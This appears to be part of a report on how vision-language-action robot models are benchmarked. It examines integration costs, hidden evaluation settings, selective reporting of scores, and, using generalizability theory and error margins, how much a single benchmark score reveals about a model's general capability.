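Most robot benchmarks are tied to a particular simulator and to particular versions of other software. LIBERO needs Python 3.8 and the simulation package robosuite, ManiSkill2 needs Python 3.10 and the SAPIEN package, and CALVIN needs PyBullet. Choi and colleagues note that no single installation can run all three. Each benchmark also has its own objects, textures and robot descriptions to install. With these files included, the benchmarks that Choi and colleagues support take up between 4.7 GB (RLBench) and 35.6 GB (RoboCasa).

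The models' software requirements also conflict with one another. CogACT, a VLA from 2024, needs exactly version 4.40.1 of a common machine-learning library, while X-VLA needs version 4.44 or later. Comparing the two on one benchmark therefore requires a separate installation for each model and another for the benchmark.

Developers usually write separate test code for every benchmark they use. Testing N models on M benchmarks this way takes N × M integrations, or 78 for the six models and 13 benchmarks that Choi and colleagues' software supports. A seventh model would add 13 more, and a 14th benchmark would add six. Shared evaluation software instead connects each model and each benchmark once to a common interface, which would take only 6 + 13 = 19 integrations.

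A developer with one new model needs at most 13 of the 78, and can often copy code from another project. But Choi and colleagues point out that several projects keep their own copies of the same test code, which diverge when the benchmark's software changes. With a shared interface, the code can be short, at around 50 lines per model, though finding out what those lines must contain is often harder than writing them.

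### Undocumented settings

A model and a simulator exchange lists of numbers, and each number has to mean the same thing in both programs. If it doesn't, the test may still finish without an error message and record a low score.

Many VLAs take the robot's state, such as the position of its hand, as an input. If the test code leaves out part of that state or passes it on incorrectly, the model may plan its movements from the wrong starting position.

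Another possible mismatch is between absolute positions and relative movements. Suppose the gripper is 40 cm from the robot's base and should move to 42 cm. A model that outputs absolute positions sends the number 42, and a controller that expects relative movements commands the gripper to move another 42 cm. This mistake is easy to make when copying test code. Of the ten models in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026), nine output relative movements and one, X-VLA, outputs absolute positions.

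Rotations have several formats. Three numbers can describe an orientation as three turns made one after another, or as a single turn around a tilted axis. Because both formats use three numbers, the software can't detect a swap from the length of the list alone. The two formats also give the same numbers for some orientations, so a robot that receives the wrong one may still complete some of its tasks, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

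Other settings belong to the benchmark, and Choi and colleagues found two that the documentation leaves out. CALVIN's software has to rescale 15 numbers describing the robot and 24 describing the scene, using averages and spreads from the training data. A developer has to trace those averages and spreads through the training code. In SimplerEnv, a signal named "terminated" means only that the task's condition holds at that moment, for example that one block is resting on another. Test code that stops at this signal gives scores that are too high, because the correct test continues and the robot may still knock the block off.

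Some settings have no single value that works well for every model and benchmark. VLAs often predict several movements at once, and the execution horizon is the number of movements the robot carries out before the model receives a new observation. Ide and colleagues varied the horizon while keeping each model fixed. On SimplerEnv's WidowX robot, X-VLA succeeded in 0% of attempts with a horizon of 5 and 94% with a horizon of 30. On the Google Robot, its best horizon was 10. On LIBERO-Long, a group of longer tasks, cutting the horizon from 30 to 5 lowered X-VLA's success rate from 91.0% to 58.2%. Five other models, whose default horizon is 50, scored 4 to 18 percentage points higher there with a horizon of 5. A developer who moves to a second benchmark may therefore have to search for a good horizon again.

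The benchmark can also add unexpected text to the instructions. LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes, appends test parameters such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381" to 85% of its instructions. When Ide and colleagues removed only this text, the success rate of SmolVLA-LP, a small model fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus, rose from 7.3% to 59.0% on the tasks with varied objects. The success rates of eight of the ten models changed by at most 8.2 points on any group of tasks, so a developer who tested only one of those models might never notice the problem.

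Even a benchmark's official code may be wrong. *Faster and Better?* (2026) audited how seven benchmarks score sped-up models and found 22 places where the code departs from the intended task or protocol.

A low first score on a new benchmark is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may be weak or a setting may be wrong. One way to check is to reproduce a published score. Choi and colleagues did this for DB-CogACT, a reimplementation of CogACT, and came within three percentage points on LIBERO and SimplerEnv and within 0.3% on CALVIN. But the first person to run a model on a benchmark has no published score to compare with, so gaps in coverage make further testing harder. They can test the set-up with another model that does have a published score, but then they have to integrate that model too.

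### A training run for each benchmark

Besides correct settings, a model needs training on the benchmark's robot and tasks. Ye and colleagues note that developers typically train VLAs separately on each benchmark and process the data differently for each. Getting a second score therefore requires a second dataset, training run and checkpoint.

A second benchmark may require a much larger training dataset than the first. Kim and colleagues used 500 demonstrations for each group of LIBERO tasks. A recent protocol for RoboTwin 2.0 uses 550 for each of its 50 tasks, or 27,500 in total (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*). Models tested on SimplerEnv's WidowX tasks are usually trained on more than 50,000 demonstrations on a real robot. Good results often also require tuning the training settings to the benchmark, as Ye and colleagues observe,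 so one training run may not be enough.

Training a separate model for each benchmark also makes it unclear which model a name refers to. Ye and colleagues use the name StarVLA-α for the specialists they trained on each benchmark, and add the word "Generalist" for the one checkpoint trained on all of them. On RoboTwin's clean scenes, StarVLA-α has two specialist scores, from models with the same architecture but different weights. The model trained only on clean scenes scored 50.3%, and the one trained on randomised scenes as well scored 88.2%.

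One name can cover several checkpoints even within a single benchmark. X-VLA has separate checkpoints for the WidowX and the Google Robot in SimplerEnv. Jiang and colleagues call training one model per LIBERO group "standard practice", and CORAL, which has the best LIBERO-Long score they found, trains a separate expert for each task. A row of scores under one name may therefore describe a training recipe that works on several benchmarks when developers retrain the model for each one. Such a row is useful to somebody who plans to retrain the model, but much less useful to somebody who wants to download one set of weights and use it everywhere.

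Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because some systems that skip it still have only one score. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) includes three general-purpose language models that control a robot through a fixed software interface without any robot training. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ranks sixth among the 44 systems in the paper's comparison. These models would not need a new checkpoint for a second benchmark, but all three have results only on RoboDojo, a benchmark for two-armed robots released in July 2026. The models are very new, so more scores may follow.

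### Running time

A robot test is slow because the simulator has to compute and draw every step, and the model has to respond before the next one. Choi and colleagues found that 2,000 LIBERO attempts run one after another took about 14 hours, or 25 seconds each. Their figures imply roughly nine hours for CALVIN and just under two for SimplerEnv. RoboTwin 2.0's full protocol has 10,000 attempts, which would take about 70 hours at LIBERO's pace.

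One to three days of computing is reasonable for one final score. The time adds up during development, when researchers compare many versions of a model. Testing five versions at four points in their training would take 20 LIBERO runs, or nearly 12 days, and a second benchmark would add another 20 runs. Choi and colleagues cut the LIBERO test to about 18 minutes by running 50 copies of the simulator at once and sending the model its inputs in batches. For groups with the hardware to do this, running time is probably the smallest practical obstacle.

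### Reviewers and established benchmarks

Costs explain why developers run few benchmarks, but not why so many choose the same ones. Reuss (2025), who develops VLAs, writes in *State of VLA Research at ICLR 2026* that reviewers at most major conferences expect comparisons on standard simulators and strong scores after fine-tuning. In Reuss's view, such results help a paper get accepted but are only weakly related to how a robot performs in new surroundings. University groups also lack the staff for large tests on real robots, so many doctoral students, including Reuss, develop their ideas on simulated benchmarks.

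This is one researcher's account, not a measurement of how reviewers behave, but it fits the publication record. Song and colleagues observe that established, easy-to-run benchmarks become the default evidence of progress, even when they no longer separate the best models. Yang and colleagues estimate that LIBERO reached that point within a year of its release in June 2023. By then, the best model could be expected to succeed at least half the time on 90% of its tasks. Yet Jiang and colleagues counted 79 papers with LIBERO results from March 2026 alone.

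Jiang and colleagues also suggest that authors use the audit to argue that they "should not be required to report" on a benchmark they consider weak. That advice makes sense only if authors feel required to report on it. This expectation pushes developers to get a LIBERO score. Once they have one, testing on a harder benchmark means more work and a less impressive score.

Developers are now moving to newer benchmarks, but this doesn't necessarily raise the number of scores per model. Yang and colleagues estimate that benchmarks that were hard at their release stopped separating the best models 7 to 21 months later. Of the eight best systems in their data, five have results on only one of the four benchmarks covered, and four of those five were tested on RoboDojo. An older model tested only on LIBERO shares no benchmark with those four until someone runs further tests.

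Outsiders sometimes fill such gaps, but a score that the developer doesn't publish usually stays missing. Yang and colleagues ran 23% of their roughly 395,000 trials themselves. Jiang and colleagues, however, could include only a few models in some of their tests, because most developers do not release both the weights and the script that produced the published score. Results from a second party are also rare across AI more widely. In *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a study of public AI evaluation records, 98.2% of nearly 50,000 model–benchmark pairs have results from only one party.

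### Evidence of selective reporting

Readers can't tell from published scores alone whether a developer ran only one benchmark or ran three and published only the best result.

Some selection within a benchmark is well documented. LIBERO has no separate set of tasks for choosing between checkpoints, so developers can try several on the test itself and report the best. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect on their own small model. Picking the best checkpoint instead of the last one raised its scores on the four LIBERO groups by 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points, and its average from 95.1% to 97.6%. The leading models on LIBERO are within about two points of each other, so a gain of that size can change their order.

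Developers also choose easier test conditions. SimplerEnv's standard limit for stacking blocks is 60 steps, but Jiang and colleagues found that several models' published scores came from longer limits. X-VLA, one of four models they tested at 60 steps, stacked the blocks in 59.7% of attempts. In its published results, it passed 92 of 96 attempts across the four WidowX tasks, so it must have passed at least 20 of the 24 stacking attempts (83%). Jiang and colleagues do not say which models used longer limits, so other differences in the set-up may account for some of this gap.

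The evidence that developers choose favourable benchmarks is much weaker. Jiang and colleagues write that authors choose which benchmarks to report and tune their methods for them, so new papers almost always claim the best result on every benchmark they include. This could happen because authors drop bad results, because they tune a model until it wins, or because papers without a winning result never appear. Reuss complains that most VLA papers avoid comparison with the strongest specialised methods on RLBench. Neither Jiang nor Reuss gives a count, and Song and colleagues mention only as a possibility that developers choose favourable benchmarks. None of them identifies a developer who tested a robot model on a second benchmark and withheld the score.

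Researchers in other parts of machine learning have suspected cherry-picking for longer. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes papers that report results on an unexplained subset of a public dataset collection. To show the danger, it includes a fictional report on a worthless method. Every number in the report is real, and the method beats the standard one on all twenty datasets shown because those twenty were picked for that result. The paper stresses that it cannot establish whether any real author did this, and that some may have had harmless reasons for using a subset. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) makes the theoretical point that, with enough datasets to choose from, an author can report an improvement where there is none.

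The best-documented recent case is Meta's language model Llama 4. Meta entered a version tuned for conversational style on LM Arena, a public leaderboard, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that it differed substantially from the model Meta released. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. VLA developers normally use a different checkpoint for each benchmark. This misleads readers only when developers don't disclose it, or when readers assume the scores all come from one set of weights.

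One case doesn't show how common the practice is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested for it more systematically in language models. It estimated each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks that at least one of eight leading companies had reported and once from benchmarks that none of them had. If companies tuned for the benchmarks they report, or published only their good scores, their models should look better on the first set. The difference was not statistically significant. However, the test could miss selection by individual developers, because one company's report was enough to put a benchmark in the first set for all models.

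Scores can also be missing for innocent reasons, such as when developers drop a test that no longer separates the best models. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, for example, have no developer-reported scores on MMLU. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) treats such gaps as often deliberate, not as evidence of poor performance, and notes that strategy or cost can also explain them.

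A comparison with language models suggests that robot models have few public scores more because testing is expensive than because developers hide weak results. Developers of language models have at least as much reason to hide weak results, yet their models have about 24 public scores each, compared with 1.3 for robot models. Most language benchmarks need no simulator and no new checkpoint. The comparison is imperfect because many language-model developers are large companies with far bigger budgets than a university robotics group, but a bigger budget would help mainly by paying for tests.

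## What can a single benchmark score say about general capability?

A single benchmark score measures how well a model does on that benchmark. It is also evidence of general capability, and this evidence is stronger the more closely models' results on different benchmarks correlate. One score per model isn't enough to estimate that correlation, because a model that is good at everything can get the same score as one that happens to suit the benchmark.

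### The parts of a score

Suppose somebody cares about a range of benchmarks that all give scores in per cent. A model's score on any one of them is then a sum of five parts:

score = overall mean + general level + ease + fit + noise

The overall mean is the average score over all models and all benchmarks in the range. The model's general level is how far its average over those benchmarks lies above or below the overall mean. The benchmark's ease is how far its average over all models lies above or below the overall mean. Fit is how much better or worse the model does on the benchmark than its general level and the benchmark's ease would suggest. For example, a model trained on many recordings of a Franka arm in kitchens might fit LIBERO well. Noise is the part of the score that would change if somebody ran the test again.

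The table shows three invented models with one score each. Each explanation lists the overall mean, general level, ease and fit in that order, and leaves out noise.

| | Score | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A on Benchmark 1 | 90 | 70 + 10 + 10 + 0 | 70 + 0 + 10 + 10 |
| Model B on Benchmark 1 | 80 | 70 + 0 + 10 + 0 | 70 + 10 + 10 − 10 |
| Model C on Benchmark 2 | 70 | 70 + 15 − 15 + 0 | 70 − 10 + 10 + 0 |

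In Explanation 1, model C has the highest general level and model B the lowest. In Explanation 2 the order is reversed. Both match the scores exactly, so no analysis of these three numbers can show which is right. Running more attempts would reduce the noise but still wouldn't show which explanation is right.

Models A and B were tested on the same benchmark, so its ease affects both equally and A's 10-point lead is real on that benchmark. But the lead could still come from fit, meaning how well the benchmark suits each model, rather than from general capability. For model C, we also don't know how easy the benchmark was. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* about AI agents, which are language models that use software tools. If every model appeared on only one benchmark, they write, we could not separate general level from fit.

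This matters for language models, at least, because their fit is not always close to zero. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six statistical descriptions of how more than 4,000 models answered questions from six benchmarks. The description that best predicted held-out answers had one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. Its average error was 0.21, only slightly lower than the 0.23 for a general factor alone.

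### Chains of shared benchmarks

Suppose model B is now also tested on Benchmark 2 and scores 65. Model A beat B by 10 points on Benchmark 1, and model C beat B by 5 on Benchmark 2. Comparing both with B puts A 5 points ahead of C, although A and C were never tested on the same benchmark.

This works because the extra score, B's on Benchmark 2, fixes the differences between the models' general levels. Without it, raising C's general level by 10 and lowering the ease of Benchmark 2 by 10 would change no predicted score. With it, the same change would lower B's predicted score on Benchmark 2, unless B's general level also rose by 10. That would raise B's predicted score on Benchmark 1, and so on along the chain. To keep every predicted score the same, all the models' general levels would have to rise by 10, which leaves the differences between them unchanged. Hardy and colleagues prove that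 this holds for a chain of any length, provided there is no fit.

If no chain of shared benchmarks links two groups of models, their scores don't determine how one group ranks against the other. Statistical software may still print a single ranking, but the order between the groups comes from the software's assumptions. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, explicitly assume that on a task neither of two systems has run, each has a 50% chance of being the better one.

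Fit makes chained comparisons less reliable than direct ones. A direct comparison on one benchmark contains two fit terms, one for each model. The comparison of A with C through B contains four, and each further benchmark in the chain adds two more. If fit terms are independent and have a standard deviation of 5 points, the typical error is 7 points for one benchmark, 10 for two and 12 for three. Model A's 5-point lead over C is well within the 10-point error for two benchmarks.

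In Song and colleagues' tables, SGRv2 is the only model with scores on both RLBench and another benchmark, so comparing any other RLBench model with one tested only on LIBERO requires a chain of at least three benchmarks. This also assumes that each linking model is the same on both benchmarks it connects. If its scores come from separately fine-tuned checkpoints, the comparison is between training recipes.

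### Generalizability theory

Educational testing had this problem long before AI did. A pupil's mark in a writing exam depends partly on which essay question came up and who marked it. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory to address this, in a 1963 article and a 1972 book. In their review of the field, *Generalizability Theory*, Shavelson and Webb (1981) explain that the ideal basis for a decision would be the person's average over every question and marker the examiner would have accepted. Cronbach and colleagues call this the universe score. The practical question is how well the mark from one exam estimates that average.

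For AI models, benchmarks take the place of essay questions. The universe score is the overall mean plus the model's general level. Let Va be the variance of the general level across models, and Vr the variance of everything else that can change their order on a benchmark, namely fit and noise. When every model takes the same B benchmarks, the general level is the same in each of a model's scores, while fit and noise partly cancel out. The average score then has a variance of Va + Vr/B, of which Va comes from the general level. The correlation between the average score and the general level is

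√(Va / (Va + Vr/B)).

| Benchmarks per model (B) | Vr is a quarter of Va | Vr equals Va | Vr is four times Va |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

A correlation of 0.71 still leaves many pairs of models ranked in the wrong order. If general levels, fit and noise all follow bell curves, the model with the higher score has the higher general level in 75% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. At a correlation of 0.89, the figure is 85%.

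So the value of a single score depends heavily on the ratio of Vr to Va, and estimating that ratio requires models with several scores. Hardy and colleagues estimated it for AI agents from nine benchmarks. They project a reliability (the square of the correlation) of about 0.44 if all the tasks come from one benchmark and 0.75 if the same number of tasks is spread over all nine. These correspond to correlations of 0.66 and 0.87. The simple formula predicts a larger gain, to a reliability of 0.88. The projected gain is smaller because the number of tasks stays the same, so the noise from having a limited number of tasks doesn't shrink, and because some of the error comes from the software that connects the model to its tools, which more benchmarks don't average out.

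Reliability estimates can be very imprecise. Shavelson and Webb call the variance estimates they depend on the "Achilles heel" of generalizability theory. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.25 for a handful of language models on four safety benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. Dropping one benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58. These figures don't carry over to robots, where reliability has to be estimated by running the same robot models on several benchmarks.

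If models are tested on different benchmarks, differences in benchmark difficulty also add error to their scores, and this error can easily outweigh everything else. In the agent results, differences in difficulty between benchmarks made up about 26% of the total variance, and differences in general level between models about 3%. With those figures, the correlation between a single score and the general level would be at most 0.34 if each model were tested on a different, randomly chosen benchmark.

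Hardy and colleagues also tested two ways of ranking agents by comparing the rankings with results on four benchmarks left out of their analysis. Ranking by a plain average of each model's available scores gave a rank agreement of 0.46 with those results, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Ranking by an estimate that allowed for ease and fit gave 0.79. Each check covered only 6 to 20 models, but the result supports the idea that agents have a general level of capability that partly carries over to new tests.

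### Environments and robot bodies

The formula assumes that the benchmarks are a random sample from the range of interest. Developers don't choose robot benchmarks at random, and the available ones leave out parts of the range. If none includes wet floors or soft fruit, no number of scores can show how a model handles them.

The sample can also be broad in one respect and narrow in another. LIBERO, CALVIN and RLBench provide three sets of scenes but only one kind of robot arm. Generalizability theory deals with this by treating each kind of condition, such as the environment or the embodiment, as a separate "facet" with its own variance. Leaving out noise and the interaction between the two facets, the correlation becomes

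√(Va / (Va + Venv/E + Vbody/H)),

where E is the number of environments, H is the number of robot bodies, and Venv and Vbody are the variances of the model's fit with each. Suppose, for illustration, that Venv and Vbody are each half of Va.

| Environments | Robot bodies | Correlation with general level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.89 |

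Four benchmarks reach the 0.89 given by the simpler formula only if each uses a different robot body. With a single body, the value stays lower than it would be with four environments and two bodies, no matter how many environments are added.

*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992), a teaching module for educational testers, gives a similar example with essay questions and markers. With three questions and two markers, the reliability is 0.74. A formula that assumes only one source of error predicts that doubling the number of questions would raise it to 0.85. The correct figure is 0.82, because extra questions don't reduce the disagreement between markers.

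About half of the models in Song and colleagues' tables have simulated scores only from the Franka arm. Even when one of these models has two scores, both come from the same robot body, so they are still a sample of one for a claim about many robot bodies.

### Chance and the number of attempts

Noise is the easiest part of a score to calculate. If a model passes a share p of n independent attempts, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are their standard errors, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that.

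Suppose one robot model passes 18 of 25 attempts (72%) and another passes 20 of 25 (80%). The margin on this 8-point difference is about 24 points either way, so the second model could plausibly be anywhere from 16 points worse to 32 points better. Reducing the margin to 8 points would take roughly 220 attempts per model. SimplerEnv's WidowX tasks have 96 attempts in total, which gives a margin of 13 points on the difference between two models that score near 70%. Song and colleagues found that many studies on real robots report only 10 to 20 attempts per task. With that many attempts, a model's score of 50% on one task has a margin of 22 to 31 points.

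LIBERO's 2,000 attempts give far more precision. For two models near 98%, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 0.9 points. That isn't always enough to tell the best current models apart. Song and colleagues list nine models with averages between 98.0% and 99.1%, and most pairs differ by less than 0.9 points.

When most models score near a benchmark's maximum, a large improvement in general capability can raise the score by only a point or two. Five of the nine models also have a SimplerEnv score. These five range from 98.0% to 98.7% on LIBERO, but from 58.3% to 86.0% on SimplerEnv. Judged by LIBERO alone, they would seem almost equally good, though some of the SimplerEnv spread may come from different set-ups.

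A lead larger than the margin of error can still be doubtful. *NF-VLA* (2026) reports a new model that passed 1,967 of 2,000 LIBERO attempts (98.35%) and compares it with the 96.85% reported for π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. If the second score also comes from 2,000 attempts, the gap of 1.5 points is larger than the margin of 0.95. But when Choi and colleagues ran π0.5 themselves, it scored 97.7%. That cuts the gap to 0.65 points, within the margin.

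The formula also treats every attempt as independent evidence, although many attempts repeat the same task. Two tasks involving drawers accounted for 11 of NF-VLA's 33 failures. It passed 89% of attempts on those two tasks and 98.8% on the other 38, so its score on a different set of tasks would depend on how many involved drawers. To allow for this, *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff of SmolVLA Vision-Language-Action* (2026) calculates its interval from the differences between two models on LIBERO's 40 tasks, repeatedly resampling those tasks. This better indicates how the comparison might turn out on similar tasks, though still with the same arm and simulator.

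Training also adds randomness, because repeating it with a different random seed produces different weights. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) trained each of its models three times. On LIBERO's longer tasks, one model averaged 89.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points between seeds. If each score came from 500 independent attempts, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. With only three seeds, the smaller figure may be partly luck, but LIBERO also supplies a fixed set of starting positions. Reusing those positions makes scores more repeatable but doesn't make them better evidence of performance from new positions.

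Song and colleagues found that only 16.7% of the 582 papers they surveyed, or about 97, report any measure of uncertainty. They counted confidence intervals, standard errors, standard deviations across seeds or trials, and significance tests, so the share with a confidence interval is probably lower. The share reporting any of these measures was 33% for papers from 2023, 24% for 2024, 11% for 2025 and 20% for the first five months of 2026.

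### Reporting the best result

Noise can raise or lower a score, but publishing only the best results biases published scores upwards. Suppose a developer has several independent results of equal expected quality, which follow a bell curve, and publishes only the highest. On average, the published score will be too high by 0.56 standard deviations if it is the best of two, 0.85 if it is the best of three, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. If fit and noise together have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of three overstates the model's level by about 4 points on average.

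The best of several results overstates the score by less when the results are correlated, as they are for checkpoints from one training run. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of three is about 0.6 standard deviations too high. Readers could correct for this if they knew how many results the developer had to choose from, but papers seldom include that number.

A developer who runs three benchmarks and publishes the best score tends to pick the benchmark that suits the model most. If the score is high for that reason, rerunning the benchmark won't remove the bias, because the model will keep doing well on it. Developers of vision-language-action (VLA) models who feel obliged to report LIBERO have less freedom to choose a favorable benchmark, though they can still choose among checkpoints.

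Readers who look at the top of a leaderboard are selecting for luck as well as ability. If 100 models all had a true success rate of 98% on LIBERO and each made 2,000 independent attempts, the highest score would be about 98.8% and the lowest about 97.2%. The top-scoring model would probably do worse on a second run.

### Different tests under the same name

Two scores in the same column of a table may come from different tests. Choi and colleagues found that SimplerEnv has three robot configurations whose scores are not comparable: the WidowX, and the Google Robot in two kinds of simulated scene. One kind closely imitates the real camera images, and the other varies features such as lighting and backgrounds. CALVIN has two training splits, and LIBERO papers average over either four or five groups of tasks. A model that scores 98% on each of the usual four groups and 90% on the fifth averages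 98% over four groups or 96.4% over five. That 1.6-point difference is larger than the one between most leading models.

X-VLA's reported scores on SimplerEnv differ by almost 12 percentage points. Its developers report 95.8% on the WidowX tasks, while Song and colleagues list 84.0% under the single heading "SimplerEnv", probably because that figure averages several configurations. A rival that scored 90% on the WidowX tasks would rank above X-VLA if a reader compared it with the 84.0% figure, even though X-VLA did better on those tasks.

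Each version of a test is a separate benchmark, with its own difficulty and its own fit for each model. If a score matrix merges the versions into one column, differences in difficulty between versions affect the comparison between models. The merged column also links models that never took the same test, which makes the matrix look better connected than it is.

Differences in test code can have the same effect even when the tasks match. The public settings for π0.5 use an execution horizon of 50 movements, while the LIBERO example in the model's own code uses five. Ide and colleagues found that this choice changes the model's success rate by 7.2 to 14.4 points, depending on the group of tasks. They also found that one version of LeRobot, a widely used robotics library, skips a starting position after each success, so models that succeed at different rates may be tested from different starting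 positions.

Some differences in test code have little effect on the average score. When Ide and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT with its own evaluation code, scores on individual groups of tasks differed from the published ones by up to 1.4 points in either direction, but the average was the same 97.1%.

### When one benchmark is enough

Many claims are narrow, and a narrow claim needs only one good benchmark. Generalizability theory supports this. In Brennan's example, a second investigator wants to know only how well people write on the exam's three essay questions. Doing unusually well on those questions is then part of what the exam is supposed to measure, so it no longer counts as error, and the reliability rises from 0.74 to 0.88. But Brennan notes that this investigator can't draw conclusions about other questions.

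The results for AI agents show the same contrast on a larger scale. On each of the nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking complete systems, meaning a particular model with particular software around it. When they used the same scores for the broader purpose of ranking the underlying models, whatever the software, the reliability was between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding even an unlimited number of tasks to a benchmark would have raised this second reliability by at most about 0.10.

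One benchmark is enough to support a claim limited to its tasks, scenes and robot body if the test has enough attempts, the protocol is the same for every model compared, and the scores are not all near the maximum. The developer also has to choose the checkpoint without looking at the test results, or report how it was chosen. At least one condition, such as the starting position, has to vary between attempts. Otherwise, the claim is only that certain recorded attempts succeeded.

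Kim and colleagues' new training recipe for OpenVLA raised its LIBERO score by nearly 19 points. That gain is far too large to be chance, so it is good evidence that the recipe improves performance on LIBERO. These scores can't establish the broader claim that the recipe would also help a humanoid robot in a warehouse.

Buyers often have narrow needs too, but these seldom match an existing benchmark. Someone who wants a robot to pack one product on one line needs a single test of that job, and a high LIBERO score is a poor substitute. Song and colleagues likewise treat LIBERO scores as evidence of skill on the benchmark's own tasks, and the scores should not be read as evidence about physical robots.

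A single benchmark can also refute a broad claim. If a developer says that a model works reliably in every kitchen and on every robot arm within a stated range, a 20% success rate on one correctly run benchmark from that range would disprove this. A 98% success rate there wouldn't confirm the claim, because the rest of the range would still be untested.

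## What happens when one model is tested across many environments and robot bodies?

Robot models that score about the same on one benchmark often score very differently on another, and sometimes their ranking reverses. A single checkpoint can do well in several environments and on several robot bodies, but the best evidence for this comes from a checkpoint whose training data covered all of them. Even small changes to a familiar benchmark can reduce a high score to almost zero.

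### Equal on LIBERO, far apart elsewhere

Ye and colleagues compare StarVLA-α with other VLAs on four simulated benchmarks that together use five robot bodies. The table gives some of the success rates as percentages. The Google Robot scores come from the scenes that closely imitate real camera images, and the RoboTwin scores come from randomised scenes.

| Model | LIBERO | SimplerEnv, WidowX | SimplerEnv, Google Robot | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa-GR1 |
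|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 31.3 | 63.0 | – | – |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 46.9 | 72.7 | 76.8 | 37.0 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 97.0 | 62.0 | 67.7 | – | 47.6 |
| StarVLA-α, specialists | 97.9 | 64.6 | 76.0 | 88.3 | 53.8 |
| StarVLA-α, generalist | 97.8 | 65.2 | 74.3 | 87.8 | 57.3 |

(The paper prints 98.8 as the specialists' LIBERO average, but the four group scores beside it average 97.9.)

OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T-N1.6 score within 0.2 points of one another on LIBERO, but on the WidowX tasks, GR00T scores twice as high as OpenVLA-OFT. The better choice between π0.5 and GR00T depends on the robot. π0.5 scores 5 points higher on the Google Robot, while GR00T scores 15 points higher on the WidowX and 11 points higher on RoboCasa-GR1's humanoid.

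Some of these gaps are more reliable than others. GR00T's RoboCasa-GR1 score comes from 4,800 attempts, and if π0.5's does too, the margin of error on the 11-point gap is only about 2 points. The WidowX tasks usually use 96 attempts, which would give a margin of about 14 points, just under the 15-point gap. On the Google Robot, even 200 attempts per model would give a margin of 9 points, so π0.5's lead there may be due to chance.

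Ye and colleagues also report two sets of scores for GR00T. One table lists 62.0% on the WidowX and 67.7% on the Google Robot, while the table comparing generalists with specialists lists 67.8% and 35.2%. The appendix gives 35.2% as the score of an older version, GR00T N1.5, so the second table may mix scores from the two versions. Both tables put GR00T ahead of π0.5 on the WidowX and behind it on the Google Robot, but the Google Robot gap is 5 points in the first table and 37.5 in the second.

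Most of these scores come from specialist models, so a reversal can also mean that one team tuned its model more heavily for a benchmark, rather than that the model suits the robot better.

The models' ranking partly carries over from one test to another. The full comparison adds two models, π0 and π0-FAST, for a total of six with scores on both LIBERO and SimplerEnv. The rank correlation is 0.54 between LIBERO and SimplerEnv's WidowX robot, 0.71 between LIBERO and its Google Robot, and 0.89 between the two SimplerEnv robots. StarVLA-α ranks first on all three, though these results come from its own developers. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern suggests that scores depend on both a model's general ability and how well it suits the particular environment and robot.

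Results are similarly mixed within a single benchmark. StarVLA-α's specialist beats GR00T by 6 points on average over RoboCasa-GR1's 24 tasks, but it wins on only 13 of them. Four tasks account for the whole lead, and GR00T averages about one point higher on the other 20. In those four, the robot puts a can or a cup in a drawer, milk in a microwave or wine in a cabinet, then closes the door or drawer. GR00T succeeds in 8.5% to 16.5% of attempts and StarVLA-α in 42% to 81%.

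The amount of training data can also change which model scores higher. With only RoboTwin's 50 clean demonstrations per task, π0.5 scored 60.2% in clean scenes and StarVLA-α scored 50.3%. Adding 500 randomised demonstrations per task put StarVLA-α ahead, 88.2% to 82.7%.

### The same tasks in three simulators

Benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their simulators, so a reversal between two of them is hard to explain. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reduces this problem by matching nine tabletop tasks across the simulators of the VLA-Arena, SimplerEnv and REALM benchmarks. The researchers ran five models on these tasks. Where they had to build new tasks, they fine-tuned every model on the same demonstrations. They then altered the scenes' appearance, the object layout or the wording of the instructions.

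| What changed | VLA-Arena, best to worst | SimplerEnv, best to worst | REALM, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | π0.5, π0-FAST, π0, N1.7, N1.6 | N1.7, N1.6, π0.5, π0, π0-FAST | π0.5, N1.7, π0-FAST, π0, N1.6 |
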